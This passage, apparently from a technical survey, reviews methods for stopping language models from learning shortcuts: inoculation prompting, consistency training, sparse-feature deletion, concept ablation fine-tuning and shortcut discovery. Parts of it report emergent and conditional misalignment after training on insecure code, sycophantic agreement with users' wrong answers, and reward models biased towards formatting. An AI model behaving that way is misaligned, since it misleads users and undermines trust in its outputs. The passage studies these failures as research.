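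They measured accuracy separately for each of the five scores, averaged the results, and repeated the training at least ten times. The best sentence recovered most of the accuracy that the model lost by training on the skewed reviews. The inoculated model also did much better than Llama before any fine-tuning, so the sentence didn't just stop the model from learning. The control sentences also made the training prompt different from the test prompt, but they did much worse than the ambiance sentences, so that difference alone can't explain most of the benefit.

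Descriptions of the pattern worked better than commands to follow it. Stating that ambiance was a category also helped, which made clear exactly which reviews were meant. The sentence with exact scores did slightly worse, although it described the training data most accurately.

Wichers and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary prompts and then warned it at test time that scores range from 0 to 4 "regardless of category". The warning made only a small difference, though it was the best of several they tried. This is close to the experiment missing from the work on focus instructions. The result suggests that an instruction does little once a model has learned the shortcut, although the warning was not a direct instruction to ignore ambiance.

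In a second version, every training review that mentioned food had a score of 3 or 4, and the prompts had no topic tags, so the model had to detect the topic from the text. Inoculation again did significantly better than all the baselines, so its success doesn't depend on the tags.

### Why a request might prevent learning

The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model only to the extent that its answers differ from the training answers. If the prompt already makes the model favour reviews that mention ambiance, training should build less of that preference into the model.

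Suppose a lukewarm review mentions ambiance and has a score of 3, and the untrained model gives "3" a probability of 40% with an ordinary prompt and 80% with the inoculation sentence. The loss is 0.92 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. With the ordinary prompt, training can lower the loss by teaching the model that ambiance means a higher score, but the inoculation sentence achieves most of that reduction before any training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" and measures it by the difference between the two log probabilities, here 0.69.

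In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical model of the process. T is how strongly a model shows some trait, such as relying on ambiance:

T(after, no request) − T(before, no request) = k × [T\* − T(before, with request)]

"Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning with the request in the prompt. T\* is the level of the trait that best fits the training answers, and k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the request.

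Suppose the untrained model follows the ambiance pattern on 10% of the reviews that break it, T\* is 100% and k is 0.9. If the inoculation sentence raises reliance to 70% before training, the trained model ends up at 10% + 0.9 × (100% − 70%), or 37%, with ordinary prompts. A sentence about shoe sizes leaves reliance at 10% before training, so the trained model ends up at 91%. The formula therefore predicts that sentences which elicit the shortcut most strongly from the untrained model will protect it best.

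Wichers and colleagues checked this prediction. For each sentence, they took the untrained model's accuracy on reviews that fit the pattern and subtracted its accuracy on reviews that reverse it. The correlation between this gap and accuracy after inoculated training was 0.90, but the calculation covers only a handful of sentences, including controls. If the ambiance sentences score high on both measures and the controls score low on both, the correlation will be high even if the gap is a poor guide to which ambiance sentence is best. In three other settings, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

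The evidence for the general idea is fairly good. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed the technique independently, also found that the prompt's meaning matters. When they trained models on insecure code, prompts that described the bad behaviour prevented it from spreading to other tasks, but an irrelevant prompt did not. In a separate experiment on writing style, Wichers and colleagues estimated k for 32 combinations of traits and prompts, and it was consistently close to 1.

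The same experiment shows how inoculation can fail. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained on playful, brief answers with prompts that asked for brevity, it learned to be playful but hardly became briefer. But when it was trained on empathetic, playful answers with prompts that asked for playfulness, it learned neither trait. Asking for a playful answer also makes the answer more empathetic, so the model had less empathy left to learn from training.

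The formula fits the ambiance experiment less well than the correlation suggests. It assumes that the training answers determine T\*, but both sentiment and the shortcut fit those answers, so the training data doesn't determine how the model should score a review where the two conflict.

Inoculation can also work in a less interesting way. If every training prompt contains the same sentence, the model may tie everything it learns to that sentence and show less of it when the sentence is gone. This corresponds to a low k in the formula. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Riché and Warncke (2026) attribute part of inoculation's effect to this mechanism, since any fixed prompt can produce it. The weak results for the food and shoe size sentences suggest that this mechanism was a small part of the effect on ambiance.

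### The shortcut remains available

An inoculated model can still use the shortcut. When Wichers and colleagues put the ambiance sentence back into the prompt at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than the model they had trained without inoculation. We would expect this if the model has learned to use the shortcut on request, but it becomes a problem if an ordinary prompt resembles the request.

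Several studies found this problem with other kinds of bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models learned to write insecure code in reply to requests with an educational purpose. They seemed well behaved in standard tests, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the test prompt had a similar educational framing. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought a behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity was a better predictor than similar wording, though the evidence is only correlational.

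Forbidding the behaviour in a prompt can even bring it back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a specially trained token to request the behaviour, and negating that request often still produced misaligned answers. If shortcuts behave the same way, telling an inoculated model that ambiance reviews do *not* have higher sentiment could make it score those reviews higher. Mentioning the topic is not always harmful, however, since the warning that scores range from 0 to 4 "regardless of category" slightly improved the results of most inoculated models.

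One remedy is to omit the request from some training examples. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), 5% of the original examples showed only the wanted trait. The researchers repeated these clean examples until they filled a quarter of the training positions, and paired them with neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negations of the request. This reduced the leakage to about the level of models trained only on clean examples.

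For a spurious correlation, a clean example would be a review that breaks the pattern, such as a glowing review that doesn't mention ambiance. The ambiance training set has no such reviews. A developer who has some could also give them more weight in training, and it would be useful to compare that with asking for the shortcut.

### Someone has to describe the shortcut

The main practical limit of inoculation is that a developer must know about the shortcut before training and be able to describe it. Unlike Group DRO, inoculation doesn't require labeling the spurious feature in every text, but a wrong guess about the shortcut gives little protection, as the control sentences show. Some shortcuts would also be hard to describe in a sentence, such as the many small differences in wording that let classifiers guess gender from biographies without names or pronouns.

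The wording can matter too, sometimes for no obvious reason. In an experiment on models that agree with a user's wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues got much worse results when they changed "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if". A developer can compare wordings by how strongly they elicit the shortcut, but she needs some reviews that break the pattern to do this. Even a good description of the shortcut may not be enough if the untrained model doesn't act on it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts only weakly elicited some traits, and the theory predicts little protection in such cases.

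### Consistency training on a learned shortcut

Consistency training trains a model to give consistent answers, for instance across several attempts at the same question. Most versions need neither correct labels nor a description of the shortcut. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested its effect on a model that had already learned the ambiance shortcut.

They first fine-tuned open models, without inoculation, on 2,019 CEBaB reviews that fit the ambiance pattern, then tested them on 4,279 reviews that break it. The models followed the pattern on 40.3% of the test reviews on average, so they had learned the shortcut only partly, even though no training review contradicted it.

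Next, they applied seven kinds of consistency training. In the first five, the model produces new answers and then trains on them. The last two use pairs of prompts, one with a biasing cue and one without. The table shows how reliance on ambiance changed in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| Method | Runs in which reliance fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer the model is most confident in | 28% | +2.2 |
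| Generate answers in different ways and let another model choose | 61% | −3.9 |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | 36% | +2.5 |
| Draft an answer, then revise it | 48% | +0.1 |
| Attach the model's own score to each answer | 60% | −2.7 |
| Match internal activations with and without the cue (ACT) | 30% | +9.5 |
| Match answers with and without the cue (BCT) | 70% | −13.2 |

Across all methods and model sizes, reliance fell in 86 of 173 runs, almost exactly half. Africa and Mani call this genuine neutrality, in contrast to sycophancy, which consistency training usually made worse. Neutral here means only that the changes had no consistent direction. Individual runs of the first five methods often changed a good deal, with standard deviations between 8 and 12 points.

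The choice of reviews may explain why the first five methods had so little effect. The models apparently produced their new answers for the other half of the same filtered training set. If so, the shortcut and the sentiment indicated the same part of the scale in every review, so the new answers contained almost no information about which one to use.

BCT looks like the most promising method, but its result was not statistically significant, and it may have damaged the models. Across all the behaviours in the study, models scored 25.7% after BCT on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. They scored about 52% after the first five methods. A model that has lost much of its ability could follow the ambiance pattern less often without judging sentiment any better. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) used BCT differently,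 applying it after inoculation, and found that it reduced the misalignment that still appears when a prompt resembles the original request.

The first five methods worked much better on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Reliance on ambiance fell in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average. But all ten runs started from two models that had learned the shortcut, each trained with one random seed, so it is too early to conclude that consistency training removes shortcuts from larger models.

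## Removing the feature inside the model

Focus instructions and inoculation both leave a model able to use the shortcut, and both require someone to describe it before training. A more direct approach is to find where the model represents the shortcut and delete that representation, which only requires a person to recognise the shortcut when they see it.

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. In Pythia-70M, the small model used in several of these experiments, the list has 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space represents a feature if the feature's presence in the text moves the point that way. For example, the activations for biographies of women might lie further along some direction v than those for biographies of men.

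If v has length 1, the dot product v · x measures how far the activations x lie along it. To delete the feature, one subtracts that much of v:

x′ = x − (v · x) v

v · x′ is then zero for every text, so later layers get no information from that direction. The formula x′ = x − VVᵀx deletes several directions at once, where the columns of the matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions.

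Suppose a model had only two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then v · x = 2, and x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). x′ has no component along the gender direction v, but the first activation has also fallen from 2 to 0.8. A classifier that predicted profession from that activation would lose more than half of its signal. The projection leaves the core feature unchanged only if its direction is perpendicular to the gender direction.

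This technique comes from linear concept erasure. Researchers use texts labelled for an unwanted concept to find the directions in the model's representations that predict it, then project those directions out. The labels have to distinguish the concept from the task, which they can't do if every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without such labels. It rewrites the activations as a sum of many possible features, few of them active at once:

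x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active the feature is, b is a constant and ε(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Training minimises this error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. To ablate feature i, one sets f_i to zero, which subtracts f_i(x) v_i from the activations. Unlike the projection, this leaves in place anything else that lies along v_i.

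### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced the best-known test of this idea, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in 2024. It starts from the classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier is one linear layer on top of a frozen Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues used autoencoders for every layer of Pythia, each with 32,768 features.

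They first looked for the features that drive the classifier, by estimating how much its loss would rise without each one:

effect of feature i = loss(x with f_i = 0) − loss(x)

A feature's effect is the amount the classifier's loss rises when the feature is deleted. For example, if deleting a feature lowers the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled profession from 90% to 60%, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is about 0.4. Deleting the features one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from the gradient of the loss at ten points between zero and each feature's actual value. They kept the 67 features with a large enough estimated effect. These included both gender features and profession features, because both help the classifier on the biased data.

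Next, the researchers judged whether each feature was relevant to the task. They looked at the passages of general text that activated each feature most and at the words that became more or less likely when they deleted it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for deletion. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. This step used no new labels or biographies.

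They then set the 55 features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased biographies to restore any accuracy in predicting professions that was lost through the deletion.

The table gives results on the balanced set, in percent. The gender score is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, and a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

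| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 sparse features deleted, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle: trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

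Because the four groups are equally large, the classifier's accuracy on people of the typical gender for their job exceeds its accuracy on the others by 100 less than twice the gender score. This gap fell from 74.8 points to 8.0 after the deletion and 4.0 after retraining. The retrained classifier came close to the oracle even though every training example still supported the shortcut. Reweighting and Group DRO can't help in that situation.

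The concept bottleneck is an informative baseline because it also uses human knowledge but no extra labels. Its classifier can use only the similarity between a biography and 20 words that a person chose, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". The person specifies the core feature instead of the shortcut. This works fairly well, but the classifier can't use any evidence about the job that the 20 words don't cover.

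Two other rows test the choice of what to delete. For these, the researchers used the balanced labels to find the 55 features, or the 55 neurons (single activations), with the most influence on the gender score. Deleting the features they had picked by reading worked just as well on average as deleting these 55 features, and better on the worst group. Deleting the neurons worked much worse. Marks and colleagues could also interpret practically none of the neurons, which made human judgement almost impossible. When people rated how interpretable the most influential units were, from 0 to 100, sparse features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0.

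### CircuitLasso and larger models

Yin and colleagues repeated the test with a cheaper way of finding the features, CircuitLasso. They train a linear classifier directly on the sparse features z from one layer and penalise the size of its weights A:

minimise over A: prediction loss(y, A · z) + λ × Σ |A_j|

The penalty pushes most of the weights to or near zero. A person then examines the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero. The method doesn't need gradients through the language model, so it took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M and 107.4 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 257.6 and 908.4 seconds for SHIFT. These times exclude the human work, which probably takes far longer than the computation because there are 41 to 71 features to examine per run. The practical saving is therefore smaller than it looks.

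On Pythia-70M, the two methods were about equally accurate. After retraining, CircuitLasso reached 94.2% accuracy on professions and 88.7% on the worst group. The next table gives the results, in percent, for Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

| Classifier | 2B: profession | 2B: gender | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: gender | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
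| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 | 50.2 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, then retrained | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

Without retraining, deletion worked much worse on these models than on Pythia. The gender score was near 50%, so the classifier no longer relied on gender, but on the 2B model SHIFT was still right for only 43.7% of one group. The scores imply that its accuracy averaged about 71% across female professors and male nurses, so it must have been right for about 99% of the other group. The edited classifier therefore seems to have given one of the two job labels far too often, whatever the person's gender. Deleting the features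 probably lowered the score for one profession, so the classifier's threshold no longer fit, which retraining can fix.

A gender score of 50% is therefore not enough to show that an edit worked. In earlier tests of spurious correlations, low worst-group accuracy usually meant that the model relied on the shortcut. Here it can also mean that the deletion damaged the classifier.

Feature deletion also has less advantage over the simple baseline, a concept bottleneck, on the larger model. On Pythia, retrained SHIFT beat the bottleneck by 21.3 points on the worst group. On Gemma-2-9B, the bottleneck and retrained CircuitLasso both scored 91.5%, and the bottleneck needs only 20 job words, which a person can choose in a few minutes. A large model may tell professors and nurses apart too easily for this test to show what feature deletion adds.

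### Deleting directions during training

SHIFT removes a shortcut after a classifier has learned it, whereas Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) removes the unwanted directions during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues presented an early version of CAFT that used only sparse-autoencoder features in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025). *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) describes the general method.

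The researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that might lead it to the wrong rule. They use either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. This step requires only the training data or the fine-tuned model's replies to ordinary prompts, not examples of the model going wrong. A person interprets the directions and picks the unwanted ones. The researchers then fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activations with the projection x′ = x − VVᵀx.

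The projection also affects what the model learns. During training, the gradient measures how changes in the model's activations would affect the loss. The projection removes the gradient's component along the deleted directions too, so training does not push the model to write more of the unwanted concept into them and has to lower the loss in some other way.

In one test, the model must complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun. Throughout the training data, the correct pronoun also matches a link between gender and profession, which the test data reverse. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model relied on the link between gender and profession. With the gender-related features ablated, it learned the grammatical rule, and Casademunt and colleagues report that the spurious correlation disappeared completely.

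In the double multiple-choice task, every prompt contains two questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, each with its own set of answers. The model should answer one and ignore the other, but answering either one fits the training data. The researchers selected the intended question by ablating features related to the other topic. For some pairs of topics, this raised accuracy on the reversed test from near 0% to near 100%. This is a clean demonstration of control because ablating features related to the intended question's topic instead would presumably produce the opposite rule from the same data.

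The early method, used in the 2025 version, succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios. The later method may have a different success rate. One failure involved two questions about grammar, one on whether a verb agreed with its subject and the other on pronouns. The researchers couldn't find features that belonged to only one of the two questions.

The ICML paper also applies CAFT to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold without making the model worse at the training task. This suggests it could help with shortcuts that are hard to describe in a sentence, but developers who can collect examples of the behaviour they want would probably do better to train on those. CAFT also blocks only the concepts that someone selected, so if the training data fit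 a third rule that nobody noticed, the model may learn that rule.

### Other internal edits from 2026

Reading a model's internal state can also help correct its answers without finding the shortcut. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They asked every question twice, once with a male and once with a female word in the prompt, and left the summary unchanged. Gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis, but for Llama 3.1 8B the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

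Their method applies the model's output layer to its intermediate layers, which gives a running preference between "yes" and "no". It compares an early layer with the last one and adjusts the final preference m:

m′ = m + 2αe

If the early preference has grown clearly stronger by the last layer, e equals the early preference and reinforces it. If the early preference was for "yes" and hardly grew, e has the opposite sign. In all other cases, including those where the early and late layers disagree, e is zero and the answer does not change. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

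With Llama, this corrected 17.7% of wrong answers and made 1.3% of right ones wrong. A prompt telling the model to rely only on clinical findings made more answers wrong than it corrected. Sakib and colleagues' method reduced the share of answers that changed with gender from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but the share rose for two of the 16 diseases. Most of the reliance on gender remained, which isn't surprising because the method deletes no feature and only changes the final choice between two answers. Its main advantage is that a hospital could use it without knowing which irrelevant details affect the model.

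Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the model's weights instead of its activations. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into simple components, ordered by size:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Here σ_i is the size of a component, and u_i and v_i are its directions. They keep only the largest components and add the result back to the original weights. They hypothesize that fine-tuning stores the main task in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones.

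The experiments covered three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI and two other datasets. The measure was the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that don't. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the gap shrank by 23% to 68% while accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract gives a larger figure, a reduction of up to five times, which would be 80%. The best setting kept only 5% to 20% of the components. Discarding large or random components instead worked less well.

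Truncation also moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, which may explain part of the benefit. In a boundary case, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in the training data. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on balanced reviews to about 51%, and keeping only 5% of the components raised it to 87%. But the original model already scored 88%, so the edit mostly undid the training. The model could probably already judge sentiment, which would make the marker the main new thing to learn. Sun and Troitskii call the marker the only signal available to fine-tuning, but the reviews still expressed a sentiment.

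The truncation itself needs no group labels. However, Sun and Troitskii used data balanced across groups to choose how much to discard, and a developer without such data would have to guess.

The third test again uses sparse features, now in the reward models that score answers during training. Many of these models give higher scores to answers with headings and bullet points, even when a plainly formatted answer is more accurate. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They then chose the ten sparse features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with the formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

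They applied this to six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which style can favour the wrong answer, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average. The paired answers make the features much easier to identify because only the formatting differs within each pair. That advantage disappears for a shortcut that can't be added or removed without also changing the content.

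Besides deleting features, Sun and colleagues replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This alone changed scores noticeably, even in the ten early layers where reconstruction was good. In later layers the reconstruction was too poor to use, probably because they had borrowed autoencoders made for the original Llama rather than for the reward models. The fairest comparison for an edited reward model is therefore the same model with the reconstruction but no features deleted.

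### When deletion fails

Deletion works well only if the model represents the shortcut separately from the core feature. Markdown is close to the ideal case because most of the features that respond to it are in the first few layers, before the model has combined much of the text's meaning. Sun and colleagues report that even for Markdown, suppressing the raw difference in activations without an autoencoder seriously damaged the reward models. CAFT's failure on two grammar questions shows the same problem with concepts that are closer together.

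Better autoencoders might separate more concepts, but they can't separate gender from profession when a single concept is evidence of both, as a surgical specialty may be. Deleting the feature for that specialty would make the classifier less accurate, and keeping it would preserve some information about gender. This trade-off rarely arose in the test of SHIFT because professors and nurses share so little vocabulary. Attorneys and paralegals would be a harder test because they share more.

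Human raters can also misjudge features. They usually see the passages that activate a feature most, and the feature may mean something else when it is only weakly active. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters tended to describe features by topic and overlook grammar, although the raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety. Human judgement still helps, however. In the experiment on professors and nurses, it did at least as well as selecting features with balanced labels. In the work on emergent misalignment, removing directions that researchers had chosen by interpretation reduced harmful answers more than removing random ones. Automated labelling would save much of this work, but so far it has been less reliable in CAFT.

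A person can only judge features that the autoencoder has found. *Decoding Dark Matter* tested this limit by running SHIFT with autoencoders given extra training on 8 million tokens of text similar to the biographies. Worst-group accuracy rose by 12.5%, which suggests that general-purpose autoencoders miss features that matter for a particular task. However, the researchers used the balanced labels, rather than their own reading of the features, to choose what to delete, so the result doesn't show that a person would have recognised the new features.

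The hardest assumption to check is that no other copy of the shortcut remains. In SHIFT, the autoencoders fail to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. The edit leaves this part in place, and it could carry information about gender. CircuitLasso's classifier receives only the sparse features, so the unreconstructed part doesn't reach it. This may be one reason its gender score on Pythia was 50.1% before retraining, compared with 54.0% for SHIFT.

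CircuitLasso may also miss copies when two features carry nearly the same information, because a penalty on the size of the weights often leads the classifier to use one and ignore the other. A person would then see and delete only the feature the classifier uses, and a retrained classifier could switch to the other.

Using gender still helps a classifier on the biased biographies, so retraining should bring the shortcut back if gender is easy to read from the edited activations. The shortcut mostly did not return. Across the three models and both methods, retraining changed the gender score by about two points at most, and every retrained classifier scored below 53%.

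This is good evidence that little gender information remained in a form that the new classifier tended to use, but weaker evidence that the information was gone. The researchers retrained only a linear layer, which can't detect more complicated patterns, and professions were easy to recognise without gender. Yin and colleagues describe the gender score as a measure of how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's internal representation, but their figures for SHIFT on Pythia come from Marks and colleagues, who compared the classifier's answers with gender.

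A stricter check would train a new, nonlinear classifier to predict gender from the edited activations, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did from biographies stripped of names and pronouns. If this classifier scored well above chance, the activations would still contain information about gender, and further fine-tuning of the whole model could bring the shortcut back.

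## What a test result says about bias in real use

An experimenter who changes only one word in a set of film reviews can show that the word affects a model's answers and that retraining the model stops this. Many studies of bias can't support causal claims like these, but the claims cover only one known feature, one model and one task.

People usually run such tests to learn whether the model has other shortcuts, whether it will cope with new data, how it will treat people in real use, and whether its decisions will be fair. A controlled test doesn't establish any of these things, and the separate evidence on each is mixed.

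### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Most of the tests so far started from a shortcut that someone had planted or already suspected. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts that nobody has planted or suspected. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation word in the hypothesis. Each pattern is written as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

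UNMASK also edits texts to check whether a classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new version without being told the correct one. If the edit clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut.

On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. After removing faulty and duplicate ones, the researchers had 172 left and kept the ten with the best scores. They chose the limit of ten themselves, so it doesn't show how many shortcuts MNLI contains. The edits confirmed nine of the ten on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. The confirmed patterns include word overlap and negation, which researchers had already found by hand. Finding these again is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than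 finding new ones would be, because GPT-4o was very likely trained on papers about MNLI's shortcuts.

The pattern with the strongest statistical link pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, and it multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about ten. Edits to the texts did not confirm that a model uses this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this case is poor evidence for it because they had only 27 usable pairs of texts and, by their own estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns they confirmed on BERT.

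A test can also indicate a shortcut that the model doesn't use. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Five of the six failures were among the 50 MNLI edits, and those five had arguably changed the label. If a tenth of the edits change the correct label, and a good classifier lowers its probability for the old label by 70 points on those, the average falls by seven points even if the classifier uses no shortcut. The confirmed effects on BERT range from 6.7 to 15 points. But the five MNLI failures were borderline, and for three of the patterns confirmed on BERT, the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's probabilities. A change of label should have affected both models, so it probably doesn't explain those three effects.

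In CivilComments, six of the ten patterns the search found contain words for identity groups. Together they cover all but two of the eight groups that WILDS uses, and the missing groups are men and women. Comments that mention men or women are less often toxic than comments that mention gay people, so a search that ranks patterns partly by how well they predict the label would tend to leave out words for men and women. The search can therefore miss a weak shortcut based on gender that could matter to a developer.

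The search also found insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Few people would call an insult a spurious sign of toxicity. UNMASK can find features that a classifier depends on, but a person has to decide which ones the classifier shouldn't use.

On each of two film-review datasets, the top ten patterns were all about sentiment, with words such as "terrible" and "excellent". The edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that the researchers could test. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success because the task is to judge sentiment. However, when sentiment words fill the top ten, a shortcut based on a name such as "spielberg" could rank lower and be missed, so the result doesn't rule out shortcuts in these classifiers.

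The patterns can still be useful. The researchers used them to divide the CivilComments training data into groups, then retrained BERT's final layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% an earlier study reported with hand-labelled groups. But the patterns have to fit into a one-line program, which rules out shortcuts such as topic or tone.

Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for correlations in RewardBench2, a set of better and worse answers for testing reward models, but they didn't test any reward model on it.

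| Part of RewardBench2 | Pattern | Which answers it favours | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request for personal information, answered with a refusal | Better | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Better | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Better | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Worse | 6.4 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Better | 3.6 |

The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of that kind of answer are when the pattern is present. The largest ratio may not reflect a shortcut, since refusing to reveal personal information is often right. The Harry Potter houses probably appear because a question asked about them. In a sixth subset of the data, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidates was significant. That subset may have no surface cues, or it may have cues that a short program can't describe.

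### Other datasets as a test of robustness

A developer who can't list the shortcuts might test the model on a dataset from another source and hope that any shortcut will fail there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* checks how well this works for models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a passage.

The researchers compared models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task. They first ranked the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation data into questions that the shortcut can answer and questions that it can't, and measured how much accuracy fell on the second kind. They then ranked the same models by their accuracy on five other datasets and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

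τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half of the pairs, as random rankings do on average. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Average relative fall in accuracy after training on it (%) |
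|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD (held-out data) | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

(The paper also gives slightly higher values of τ for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.87 and 0.78, but the order stays the same.)

If there are no ties, accuracy on TriviaQA puts about 90% of model pairs in the same order as their reliance on shortcuts. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions does so for about 55%, which is barely better than chance. Researchers have used all five datasets to test generalisation, but two were much worse guides to shortcut reliance than ordinary held-out data. The top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

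One explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. A shortcut that also works in the new dataset can raise a model's score there. That can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was the best dataset for revealing shortcuts and one of the worst for training. The researchers suspect that format also matters. Passages in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions contain unusual markers, so a test on them may mostly measure how well a model handles the markers.

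The shortcut ranking comes from SQuAD's own validation data, which probably makes held-out accuracy on SQuAD look like a better guide than it would otherwise. The study also covers few models, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.76 could easily be chance, though chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between 0.09 and 0.81. Even the better datasets were poor guides to one of the five shortcuts, a preference for answers of a certain length, for which no dataset had a τ above 0.29.

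### Stereotype tests and everyday tasks

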